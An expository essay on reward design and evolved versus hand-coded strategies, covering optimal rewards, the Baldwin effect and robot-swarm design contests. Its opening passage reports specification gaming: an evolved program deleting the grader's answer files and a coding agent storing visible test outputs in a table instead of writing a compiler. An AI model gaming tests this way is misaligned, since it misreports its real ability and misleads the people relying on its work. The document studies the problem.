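GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs, using software tests as its fitness function, so programs that pass more tests have more offspring. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly. They expected a working sorter, but their tests checked only that the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it contained no numbers out of order.

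In another experiment, researchers scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. One evolved program deleted those files. With nothing left to compare, the test gave full marks to every program in the population, including broken ones. Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs, after changing how programs were scored or banning certain actions. Each time, someone first had to read the program instead of relying on its perfect score.

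Developers of AI models have the same problem and call it reward hacking. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (language models that write and run software) a set of visible tests, then checked their work with hidden tests that combined the same features. Asked to write a compiler for the C language, one agent instead stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had already produced a real compiler, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the table because it compared only visible scores. Deliberate exploits like this were rare, and agents more often failed hidden tests because features that worked separately didn't work together. Cheating also makes it hard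 to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR doesn't consider any of the three robust.

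## Can evolution write a better objective than a designer, and does it stay good?

In NEW TIES, a reward that tracked each agent's energy nearly wiped out the population, and an invented bonus for mating saved it. So a good reward need not be an accurate record of how an agent is doing. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the best reward by its results instead. The search for it has these steps:

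1. Fix the learner, including its learning rule and everything it can sense.
2. Write a fitness function that scores a whole life.
3. List the candidate reward functions.
4. Let the learner live in many sample worlds with each candidate, and score each life.
5. Keep the candidate with the highest average fitness.

If h is the history of one life and F(h) is its fitness, the optimal reward r* is the candidate r that maximises E[F(h)], the average fitness over worlds and luck. The learner receives only rewards, not F(h).

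If the candidate rewards include fitness itself, given out step by step, the winner can't do worse than fitness on average. It can do better only when something limits the learner. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that with a long enough life, an unchanging world and the right information, a learner rewarded for fitness alone would eventually behave as well as possible. Real learners have short lives and poor information, so Sorg (2011) treats the problem in *The Optimal Reward Problem* as designing rewards for "bounded agents".

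### Hungry and thirsty

The standard example is a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner has food and another has water, and the agent has to learn where each is. Eating satisfies its hunger for one step and adds one point of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and an agent that isn't thirsty has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The agent therefore has to go back and forth between the two corners.

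Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each with four values between −1 and 1, on agents that lived for 75,000 steps. This was the best one:

| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

The small but useful difference between the first two rows is how they treat thirst. If only food brings a reward, a drink brings no immediate reward, and the learner has to connect it with a meal many steps later. With the best reward function, a drink immediately raises the reward by 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and results peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some other functions kept agents free of thirst for far longer, but those agents spent so much time on water that they ate too little.

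It also helps that the first two values are below zero. The agent starts with an estimate close to zero for every action, so once it has tried one and got −0.05, the untried ones look better and it explores. A reward of 1 for eating and 0 for everything else doesn't encourage exploration this way, and it did very badly.

### Worse than acting at random

The gap is bigger in a second world. A bird lives on a 3 by 3 grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can't see the worm from a distance and doesn't remember which ends it has already checked. It plans its moves with a model of the world built from experience, which wrongly predicts worms where the bird has found them before.

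Singh and colleagues let the reward combine eating and novelty. Novelty equals 1 − 1/c if the bird last took the same action in the same situation c steps ago, so repeating an action immediately gives 0 and repeating it after ten steps gives 0.9.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
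| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms got stuck and ate about one in its whole life. The best reward gives 0.147 for a worm and 0.89, six times as much, for an action the bird hasn't taken for ten steps. Few designers would choose those numbers for a bird that is meant to eat worms.

The reward only partly makes up for the bird's poor memory. By a rough count, a bird that remembered where it had looked would need about nine steps per worm and could eat more than 1,100 worms. With the best reward, the bird needed 24 steps per worm.

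In a third world, food is inside boxes that the agent must open, but all the boxes are empty for the first half of its life. The agent learns nothing from a reward for eating during that time. The best of 54,000 rewards gave a slightly smaller penalty for a half-open box than for a closed one. The agent therefore practised opening boxes for 10,000 steps, which would have looked like a waste of time at the time, and could open them when the food arrived.

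None of these rewards evolved; a program tried every combination on a list, which is practical for two or four numbers but not for a large network. Batali and Grundy did evolve evaluations, in worlds with 16 situations and four actions. In the easiest world, each situation is a string of four bits and each action flips one bit. Situations with two 1s add a point of fitness, those with more subtract one, and the others leave it unchanged. In some of the worlds, populations evolved evaluations accurate enough to guide learning. The evaluations tended to misrepresent their world systematically, and these distortions often led to better behaviour. So evolution can by itself find evaluations that differ from fitness in useful ways, at least in very small worlds.

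### Thirty people write the reward

A designer can also write a reward that differs from fitness. In 2023, Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how well people do this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to work on the Hungry-Thirsty world. Each participant chose the four reward values, a learning algorithm and its settings, aiming to make the agent spend as many steps as possible without hunger in episodes of 200 steps. The best ten earned a $10 bonus.

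Rewarding the agent with 1 for every step without hunger would have been enough, because all the available algorithms could learn from that. However, 97 per cent of the participants added something to this reward. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

Booth and colleagues then worked out what a perfect learner would do with each participant's final reward. 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 rewards, or 53 per cent, didn't express the task.

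One of them chose rewards of −0.05 for an agent that is both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for one that is only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for one that is neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 on every step, even though each value looks sensible. If it leaves, it earns more while it eats, then gets thirsty and earns −0.05 on every step back to the water.

The table estimates how much reward one trip to the food gains and loses, compared with staying at the water. It assumes that moves never fail and that later rewards count in full. On the smaller, 4 by 4 grid that most participants used, food and water are 3 to 9 steps apart.

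| Reward | Distance | Gained by eating | Lost through thirst | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's | 3 steps | 3.3 | 1.6 | Go and eat |
| Participant's | 9 steps | 1.7 | 3.7 | Stay at the water |
| Best from the 2009 search | 3 steps | 4.1 | 0.1 | Go and eat |
| Best from the 2009 search | 9 steps | 2.2 | 0.3 | Go and eat |

The agent has a 39 per cent chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty, so most long trips end before it reaches the food. The 2009 reward function still works because it scores thirst only slightly lower than hunger alone and gives neither a positive value.

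Booth and colleagues trace most of the invalid rewards to participants' habit of ranking the four states from best to worst and assigning numbers to match, which 83 per cent did. A learner adds rewards up, so a mediocre state it can stay in may be worth more than an excellent one it has to leave. Only about 30 per cent said anything to show that they were considering this. The participant in the table was one of them, and remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go".

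The comparison with the 2009 search isn't quite fair to the participants, who had an hour, while the search tried 3,240 rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. But the participants could easily have avoided every invalid reward by writing down the task and adding nothing else.

### A reward fits its learner

Booth and colleagues also found that most participants had fitted their reward to one algorithm. They took the 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts, and retrained agents with every reward these people had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68 per cent), an earlier reward did clearly better than the final one with at least one algorithm. One participant dropped a reward that gave 27.6 steps without hunger per episode with the DDQN algorithm, and submitted one that gave 0.2.

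The 68 per cent figure is harsh because the participants' bonus depended on how well their reward function worked with their own algorithm and settings, and the retraining discarded both. Given that task, it was reasonable to design a reward function for one learner.

Large computer runs support the general point. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by testing them with one learner, then changed a single setting and ranked them again. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the order stayed the same, and 0 would mean the two orders were unrelated.

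| What changed | Rewards ranked | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Learning rate, from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, from PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, from PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |

The discount factor is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. A meal nine steps away keeps 91 per cent of its value at 0.99 and 13 per cent at 0.8, so it isn't surprising that the two learners need different rewards. Part of the disorder may be noise, since each score averages only ten agents and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. But some of the reversals are real, since one reward that worked well at 0.8 and badly at 0.99 did the same in 1,000 further trials.

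Even the 0.04 penalty for thirst didn't carry over to this version of the world, where lives were shorter. The best reward for the learner with a discount factor of 0.99 was −0.05 for any hungry state and 0.5 for any other, regardless of thirst. For PPO and A2C, two stronger algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain measure of the task, so a more elaborate reward had nothing to compensate for.

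Evolution can change the learner as well as its objective. An agent born with good habits has less to learn than its ancestors did, so the objective that suited them may no longer make much difference.

### How learned behaviour becomes innate

Ackley and Littman followed that process in the population they ran far beyond their usual limit. Among agents that learned to approach food through their inherited evaluation, those born already inclined to do so lost less time and energy on learning, so they had more children. Over many generations, agents came to be born with behaviour their ancestors had to learn, although no agent had passed on anything it had learned.

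This is the Baldwin effect, which James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. Ackley and Littman partly attribute the population's long survival to it.

The arithmetic is clearest in the puzzle that Hinton and Nowlan, in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, set their networks, in which only one setting of 20 connections is correct. Without learning, a genome with 19 correct connections is as useless as one with none, so selection has nothing to work on. Now suppose that a genome can leave some connections open, and that its owner tries 1,000 random settings of these during its life. If all the other connections are correct, the chances are as follows:

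| Connections left open | Chance of finding the answer | Average tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | About a million |
| 15 | 3% | About 33,000 |
| 10 | 62% | 1,024 |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 32 |
| 1 | Nearly 100% | 2 |
| 0 | Correct from birth | None |

Learning lets selection favor organisms that are close to a solution, even when only the complete solution is useful. Hinton and Nowlan conclude that in difficult searches, one learning trial can be almost as helpful to evolution as making and testing a new organism.

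However, the slope flattens near the top. Going from ten open connections to five raises an agent's chance of success from 62 per cent to nearly 100, but going from one to none saves it only a couple of tries out of 1,000. Morgan et al. (2020) likewise report from the theoretical literature that learning can speed up the first appearance of a useful trait but slows the last stage of its move into the genes, because an animal that reliably learns the trait gains little from being born with it. They also cite work finding that a sufficiently useful trait, once it exists, can spread just as fast in a sexually reproducing population that doesn't learn.

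Batali and Grundy found that learned behaviour became increasingly innate in only some of their worlds, depending on the details of the world and of the agents' networks.

### How good behaviour hides a bad evaluation

Once agents are born knowing what to do, they depend less on their inherited evaluation. A mutation that damages it then has little or no effect on how many children an agent has, so the damage can spread. In what Ackley and Littman call shielding, the good inherited actions protect the bad inherited evaluation from selection.

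This would explain the reversal that Mitchell and Forrest report, in which inherited evaluations of food varied less between agents than starting actions did at first, but more later. Strong selection keeps genomes alike by removing variants that don't work, so selection first acted mainly on the evaluations and later mainly on the actions.

An invented example shows how sharply the protection can fail. Suppose each agent meets a carnivore once before it breeds, and inherited behaviour alone saves some of them. In half of the remaining cases, an agent with a good evaluation learns enough to escape, while an agent with a bad one learns nothing. Mutation ruins a good evaluation in 1 per cent of births and never repairs a bad one.

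| Escape by inherited behaviour alone | Escape with a good evaluation as well | Advantage of a good evaluation | Share of agents with a good evaluation, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 200% | 98.5% |
| 90% | 95% | 5.6% | 81% |
| 95% | 97.5% | 2.6% | 61% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

If s is the advantage of a good evaluation and u is the share of births in which mutation damages it, the long-run share of agents with good evaluations is 1 − u(1 + s)/s, or zero when that is negative. In this example, good evaluations disappear once inherited behaviour alone saves about 98 per cent of the agents, even though the population then looks better adapted than ever.

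The loss shows only when the inherited behaviour stops working, perhaps because carnivores become more common in places where it doesn't help. If it now saved half of the agents at each meeting with a carnivore, agents with a good evaluation would escape 75 per cent of the time. About 24 per cent of them would survive five meetings, compared with 3 per cent of agents without one. Selection would again strongly favour good evaluations, but no agents would still have one.

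The population in Ackley and Littman's world eventually died out, and they say shielding contributed. Their claim is about one population, which they studied closely. It would take many long runs to find out how often shielding ends a population and how much of this extinction was bad luck. The 2,000-step runs of Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo are much too short to tell.

This idea has a difficulty, because these agents never stop learning. An agent that flees from carnivores but inherited the rating "carnivores are good" is punished every time it flees. After enough punishments it will stop fleeing, and a carnivore will kill it, removing its genome from the population. A bad evaluation is therefore hidden from selection only if it does its damage slowly, rarely or after the agent has bred. The bad evaluations that build up are those that wouldn't help in an emergency and those that spoil an agent's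 behaviour late in life.

To test how much of an evaluation still works, an experimenter could copy a long-lived population, replace every newborn's starting actions with random ones and leave the evaluations unchanged. If the agents learned to feed themselves and avoid carnivores, the evaluations would still be good. If they did worse than agents that don't learn at all, selection would have stopped maintaining the evaluations some time ago, regardless of the population's size. Repeating the test every few thousand steps would show when the evaluations decayed.

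The hiding effect in NEW TIES, where learning protected bad inherited behaviour from selection, is the reverse of shielding. In such agents, learning and inherited behaviour can each make up for faults in the other, and selection maintains whichever one is doing so. Griffioen and colleagues also note that related simulations often keep the population size fixed. Such a simulation could show evaluations getting worse, but not the population dying out as a result.

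### Rewards that change with experience

One way around the problem is to let both selection and experience change the objective. Bailey (2024), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tries this with a method called RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation). The simulated creatures, called Ents, live in a 20-by-20-metre world with gravity, collisions and plants that grow from seed. They eat, store fat, grow and mate, and they can starve.

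An Ent's reward has several parts, each with its own weight. An Ent inherits these weights from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward each part will bring over time. If it becomes a parent, it adjusts both based on its own life and passes them on. Meanwhile, the Ents learn their behaviour collectively, and they receive no reward for surviving.

Bailey then gave the population problems that required a large change in behaviour. The Ents stopped doing something harmful that their reward had at first encouraged, did more of what helped them, and responded suitably to new objects. Learners with a fixed reward can only find other ways to pursue the same aims, but in this experiment the aims themselves changed.

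RULE uses Lamarckian inheritance, as did one of the two schemes Ackley and Littman compared, but parents pass on an adjusted objective rather than adjusted behaviour. This should make the objective quicker to correct, because it can change within one lifetime without waiting for a useful mutation.

Using parents' experience to correct the reward probably doesn't remove the danger of shielding, because it works only for things that happen to the parents. If inherited or shared habits keep every Ent away from some danger for many generations, no parent has anything to report about it, and a bad weight can remain uncorrected. Bailey doesn't claim that the process must reach the best reward, and compares its possible dead ends to the awkward inherited bodies and habits of real animals.

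### What people still wrote

In all of these systems a search, evolution or experience chose part of the objective, and people wrote the rest:

| System | Chosen automatically | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry-Thirsty world | Four reward values | Fitness: steps without hunger |
| Bird and worms | The weights on eating and novelty | Fitness: worms eaten. Also the formula for novelty |
| Hinton and Nowlan | Which connections to fix at birth | The correct answer, and the signal that the network has found it |
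| Batali and Grundy | The evaluation network | The fitness of each of the 16 situations |
| Ackley and Littman | The evaluation network | No score, but the rules of energy, health and birth |
| Bailey | The weights in the reward | No score, but the parts of the reward, their first weights and the rule for updating them |

In the first four, a person still defines the measure of success, and a mistake in that measure would carry over into the reward. If the bird's fitness function had counted worms found instead of worms eaten, the search would have produced a reward for finding worms without eating them.

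The last two have no such measure, though their designers still helped a good deal. Batali and Grundy point out that the evaluation network in Ackley and Littman's world received the agent's health and energy as inputs. Those two quantities determine which agents die and which can breed, so a network that simply rated high values as good would have predicted success fairly well. In their own worlds, Batali and Grundy gave the agents no hint about which features of a situation affected fitness, and they argue that an animal's senses don't label those features either. Evolving a useful evaluation is much harder in these worlds, because evolution has to find which features matter before the evaluation can reward them.

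## When does the hand-coded strategy win?

Evolved strategies won most of the contests described so far, but researchers are more likely to write up an evolved program that surprises them than one that loses to an ordinary rule. In several other contests, the hand-coded strategy won or drew.

### Playing tag against a formula

In *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* (1994), Craig Reynolds evolved steering programs for two simulated vehicles on an empty plane. One vehicle chases the other, and they swap roles when the chaser gets within one vehicle length. A vehicle can turn by any angle at each step and has no momentum. In six of the seven runs, the chaser moved 25 per cent faster. A program's score is the share of a game's 25 steps in which its vehicle isn't the chaser, so two equally good programs average 50 per cent.

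At each step, a program receives its role and the opponent's position, *x* units to its right and *y* units ahead. Nothing else affects what it should do, so a person can work out the right move by geometry. The chaser should turn straight towards its opponent, and the other player should turn straight away. The chaser therefore turns by an angle whose tangent is *x*/*y*, which is 45 degrees if the opponent is 3 units ahead and 3 to the right. Reynolds calls a player that follows this rule optimal. He doesn't prove this for the whole game, in which every tag reverses the roles, but it is hard to see how anyone could improve on the rule in a single chase.

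The evolved programs earned fitness in games against random members of their own population, and Reynolds used the optimal player only to measure progress. In the most successful run, the optimal player scored 93 per cent against the first population and about 60 per cent after 22,000 programs, then drifted between 55 and 60 per cent. After about 215,000 programs, one of the best evolved programs scored 49.3 per cent in 100 games against the optimal player. That amounts to a draw, because if scores vary by 10 points from game to game, an average over 100 games is typically off by a point. In the other runs he describes, the evolved programs came close to the optimal player but didn't match it.

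The evolved programs had to approximate the angle using arithmetic and comparisons, because Reynolds hadn't given them an arctangent function. One chaser used only three fixed turns: 49 degrees right, 48 degrees left, or roughly 180 degrees. By a rough calculation, it loses between a tenth and a sixth of its forward speed by zigzagging towards a distant opponent. With an arctangent available, evolution would probably have found the optimal player quickly, but Reynolds would then have supplied most of the answer himself.

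### Evolved pilots with hand-written rules

XPilot is a two-dimensional space combat game in which ships drift, recoil when they fire and explode if they hit a wall too fast. In his undergraduate thesis, *Punctuated Anytime Learning and the Xpilot-AI Combat Environment*, Fritzsche (2011) describes his evolved pilots as "comparable" to his group's best hand-coded ones.

The evolved pilots were partly hand-coded too, because people had written their rules and a genetic algorithm tuned the numbers in them. In a rule such as "if a wall is closer than 40 units, turn away" (an invented example), evolution could change the 40 but not the rest of the rule. A pilot earned 1 point for each frame it stayed alive and 1,000 for each kill in a two-minute fight, and it lost 20 seconds of playing time each time it died. Its opponent was Sel, a hand-coded expert, in every experiment except the last. In the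 main experiment, all five populations produced pilots that consistently beat Sel, but they had trained against Sel.

The game normally runs at 16 frames per second. Fritzsche sped it up to save time and found that the pilots learned less. Average fitness rose by 18.6 points per generation at 16 frames per second, but at 1,024 it fell slightly and the ships flew straight into the nearest wall. To fix this, he evolved pilots at 128 frames per second, retested the whole population at normal speed every 15 generations, and used the results to correct the scores from the fast game. Average fitness then rose from about 350 to about 3,840.

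### People and machines design robot swarms

Robots make this problem harder, because the fast trials run in a simulator and the final test is on a real floor. Researchers at IRIDIA, a laboratory at the Université libre de Bruxelles, have run the most careful contests between human designers and automatic methods. They work with swarms, in which the goal is set for the group but each robot runs its own program.

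Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014), in *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, compared four ways of programming 20 small wheeled robots called e-pucks:

- Free human designers wrote whatever program they liked.
- Constrained human designers could only combine 12 ready-made modules. Six were behaviours, such as moving towards the light, and six were conditions for switching between behaviours, such as being on black floor.
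- Vanilla, a search program, combined the same 12 modules. It sampled random combinations and dropped those that fell behind.
- EvoStick, a genetic algorithm, evolved the 50 weights of a small neural network that connected the sensors directly to the wheels.

The human designers were five doctoral students with about two years' experience of swarm robotics. Each invented one task without knowing which methods would compete, solved a second task as a free designer and solved a third with the modules. They had four hours to solve each task. The automatic methods had 200,000 simulated runs per task, which took 2 hours and 20 minutes on a cluster of 400 processor cores. Nobody could try a program on real robots before the final test, when the team ran each program ten times, for two minutes each time.

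| Task | Result on real robots |
|---|---|
| Gather in a shelter with one open side | Constrained humans and Vanilla did best |
| Spread out as far as possible while staying connected | Constrained humans and EvoStick did best |
| Cover the floor except for black patches | All four within a few centimetres |
| Cover a white square and surround a black circle | EvoStick did worst and failed outright in 4 of 10 runs; the others were similar |
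| Gather on a black circle, using a light as a guide | Vanilla was slightly ahead of both groups of humans, and EvoStick was well behind |

Across all five tasks, the constrained human designers came first and Vanilla second. EvoStick and the free human designers did significantly worse than both. The team had expected the free designers to do best, but their programs scored well only in simulation and failed in physical tests.

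The human designers soon lost their lead. In *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015) gave Vanilla a better search method, which samples new combinations close to the survivors of the previous round. The new version, Chocolate, did significantly better than the constrained humans over the same five tasks. Its search resembles evolution because it repeatedly varies and selects designs, but people wrote the parts it combines.

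The second result is less clear-cut than the first. The team improved its search after seeing the first results but reused the humans' programs from the first study. Each task also had only one constrained human designer, so a poor result could reflect the person as much as the method.

### Why evolved networks lost the most

Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, tested whether EvoStick was simply too crude. They compared it with several advanced methods for evolving neural networks, running each method ten times on each of five missions and testing every design on real robots. In simulation, the networks generally did about as well as Chocolate's designs, and sometimes better. On real robots, they did at best slightly better than random movement. The advanced methods had no real advantage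 over EvoStick in either setting.

Every method used the same simulator, but Chocolate's designs lost much less performance in the transfer to the real world, so the simulator's errors can't fully explain the networks' losses. The random walkers behaved almost the same in simulation and in reality, which suggests that the simulator was reasonably accurate. Hasselmann and colleagues favour overfitting as the explanation, meaning that the networks had adapted to details of the simulator that the real world lacks.

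Friction was probably one of these details. Simulated robots slid along walls and past each other, while real ones got stuck. A network that relies on sliding scores well during evolution, and the score doesn't show that it depends on sliding. The simulated robots were also identical, whereas real ones differ slightly in their sensors and motors. The robots could all move in orderly circles in simulation, but on the floor some of the circles became squashed and irregular.

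A network can combine its sensor readings in a huge number of ways, and selection keeps any combination that raises the score. Chocolate can set when a robot avoids its neighbours and how strongly, but it can't invent a way of moving that works only in the simulator. Francesca and colleagues give the same explanation for the failure of the unconstrained human designers, who could also fit their programs to what they saw in the simulator.

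The choice of robot also matters. In *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023), EvoStick's programs worked better on e-pucks than on Mercator robots in simulation, but the Mercators did better in the real world. To narrow the gap between simulation and reality, *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) recommends running the same control software in both and limiting how complex the robot's movements can be at first.

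### More designers and more designs

*Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms* (Salman, Garzón Ramos and Birattari, 2024) reports a larger contest. Eight robots coordinated by leaving trails, much as ants do with scent. They shone ultraviolet light on the floor, which turned magenta and faded in about 50 seconds. Ten people, from bachelor's students to postdoctoral researchers, had four hours to design behaviours for each of four missions, using the same modules as an automatic search called Habanero. A third method evolved neural networks. Each method produced ten designs per mission, and the team ran each design once in simulation and once on real robots.

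| Mission | In simulation | On real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Gather anywhere | No clear difference | Habanero best |
| Choose the better of two regions and stay there | Habanero and humans level, networks behind | Habanero, then humans, then networks |
| Pass through a gate and gather in a region | No clear difference | Habanero best, networks worse than a random walk |
| Keep moving until a signal, then stop | Habanero and humans level, networks behind | The same |

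Overall, Habanero performed best on the real robots, followed by the human designers and then the networks. In simulation, the networks had found the gate by following the walls, but the real robots got stuck on the walls. In the last mission, the networks timed the robots' movements so that the robots usually reached a wall and stopped at about the moment the signal came on, without reacting to it properly.

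Evolved networks can win when the final test takes place in the simulator where they evolved. Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024), in *Automatic designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots*, had five simulated shepherd robots gather, scatter or herd ten "sheep". The sheep followed fixed programs that the designers couldn't see, so both the human designers and the automatic methods had to learn by trial how the sheep would react. In tests run only in simulation, the evolved networks and an automatic search over modules both did better than three experienced human designers, who could use only those modules.

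Some more recent work combines human input with automated search instead of comparing the two. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), human operators steer a swarm to demonstrate a behaviour, and a program learns a controller from the demonstrations. The team also tested the controllers on real robots.

### Toffoli's camera

In *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, Tommaso Toffoli (2000) argued that these difficulties are partly built into the use of evolution for design. He observed that after thirty years, genetic algorithms still played only a modest role as design tools in science and engineering. He thought faster computers wouldn't change this much, because an engineer has to deliver a particular product and natural evolution doesn't. Evolution produced a fast cheetah, but a stealthy one would have done just as well if it had left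 as many descendants.

He asks the reader to imagine writing a fitness function that evolves a camera, which would have to satisfy three demands:

1. It must reward useful intermediate steps in a suitable order, so that evolution keeps moving towards a camera.
2. It must not reward things that look like cameras but don't work.
3. It must take much less knowledge and effort to write than designing a camera would.

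A score based only on whether the device takes a picture fails the first demand, because a good lens in a leaky box scores nothing. The designer could award points for the lens, the shutter and the dark box separately, but must then know how a camera works, which defeats the purpose. Toffoli grants that genetic algorithms are excellent for open-ended exploration and can reduce the thought needed to improve an existing design. He also accepts that a single part, such as a lens, can evolve quickly from a simple description of its function.

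In the swarm experiments, the score for the shelter task adds up the number of robots in the shelter at each moment. It doesn't specify how the robots should get there, yet Chocolate used it to produce a program that beat a human designer's. Most of the engineering knowledge went into the 12 modules, which people wrote once and reused for every task. Toffoli is right that somebody has to supply this knowledge, but the effort is much easier to justify when it covers many tasks.

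Competition may be another way to meet the first demand. In Reynolds's game, programs competed with one another, so the standard rose as they improved, and he didn't have to write intermediate goals. Toffoli thinks races of this kind account for most of natural evolution's progress. They are harder to arrange for a camera, which has no natural opponent.

### Conditions that favour each side

A designer has the advantage when the task can be analysed. In tag, a few lines of geometry give a strategy that evolution could match but not beat with 215,000 programs. No comparable formula exists for turning a goal for 20 robots into a rule for each robot, so the human designers had to use trial and error, as evolution does, and could run far fewer trials.

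In the 2014 study, the 200,000 simulated runs for each task amounted to about 278 days of robot time. A person watching at normal speed could see at most 120 runs in four hours. People learn more from each run, though, because they can see why it fails, while the search gets only a score. If every trial had to run on real robots, a person would probably win easily. Evolution also needs time to make use of its trials, and the 2,000-step runs in the 2026 version of Ackley's world gave it very little.

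Trials that are easy to run help less when their conditions differ from those where the strategy will be used. Evolved networks herded sheep better than human designs did in simulation, but worse on real robots. The best results on the real robots came from human-written modules, whether a person or a search combined them, so the whole strategy doesn't necessarily need to be written by hand.

Whether the hand-coded strategy wins also depends on how other agents behave. Fritzsche changed the opponent every 15 generations for populations that had evolved against Sel for 100 generations. The populations hardly improved with an ordinary genetic algorithm, but adapted to each new opponent with regular retesting at normal speed. A fixed hand-coded pilot can't adapt, but neither can an evolved one once evolution stops. In tag, a hand-coded pilot doesn't need to adapt, because chasing the opponent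 directly is a good plan whatever the opponent does.

### What a fair contest requires

Francesca and Birattari (2016), in *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, reviewed their field and found no consistent practice for testing methods. Studies that proposed new ones usually didn't compare them with existing ones. The contests in this section suggest what a fair comparison between a person and evolution needs:

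- Equal effort. Four hours of a person's time and 200,000 simulations are hard to convert into one another, but both sides should at least have a chance to test and revise. The count should include hidden human work. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* describes "semi-automatic" design, in which a person looks at the result, changes the settings and restarts the search until satisfied. A contest that reports only the last search leaves that person's work out.
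- Unseen test worlds. Neither side should have practised on the final test. Robby's new layouts met this condition, while the UCLA ants' single trail didn't. For a robot, the test should take place on the real machine, and for a game player it should include unfamiliar opponents.
- All runs reported. The best of seven runs shows what evolution can do, but someone who can afford only one run needs to know the typical result. The same applies to people, so a contest needs several designers per task.
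- One yardstick, fixed beforehand. Otherwise the organisers can choose between individual score, population size and persistence after seeing who won. It also helps if the people who write the measure don't know which methods will compete.

The 2014 contest meets the last condition best, because people who weren't involved in the automatic methods wrote the tasks and the scoring. The 2024 contest meets the third condition better, with ten designs per method for every mission. But it didn't include human designers who were free to write their own programs, so we can't tell what they would have done with trails of light.
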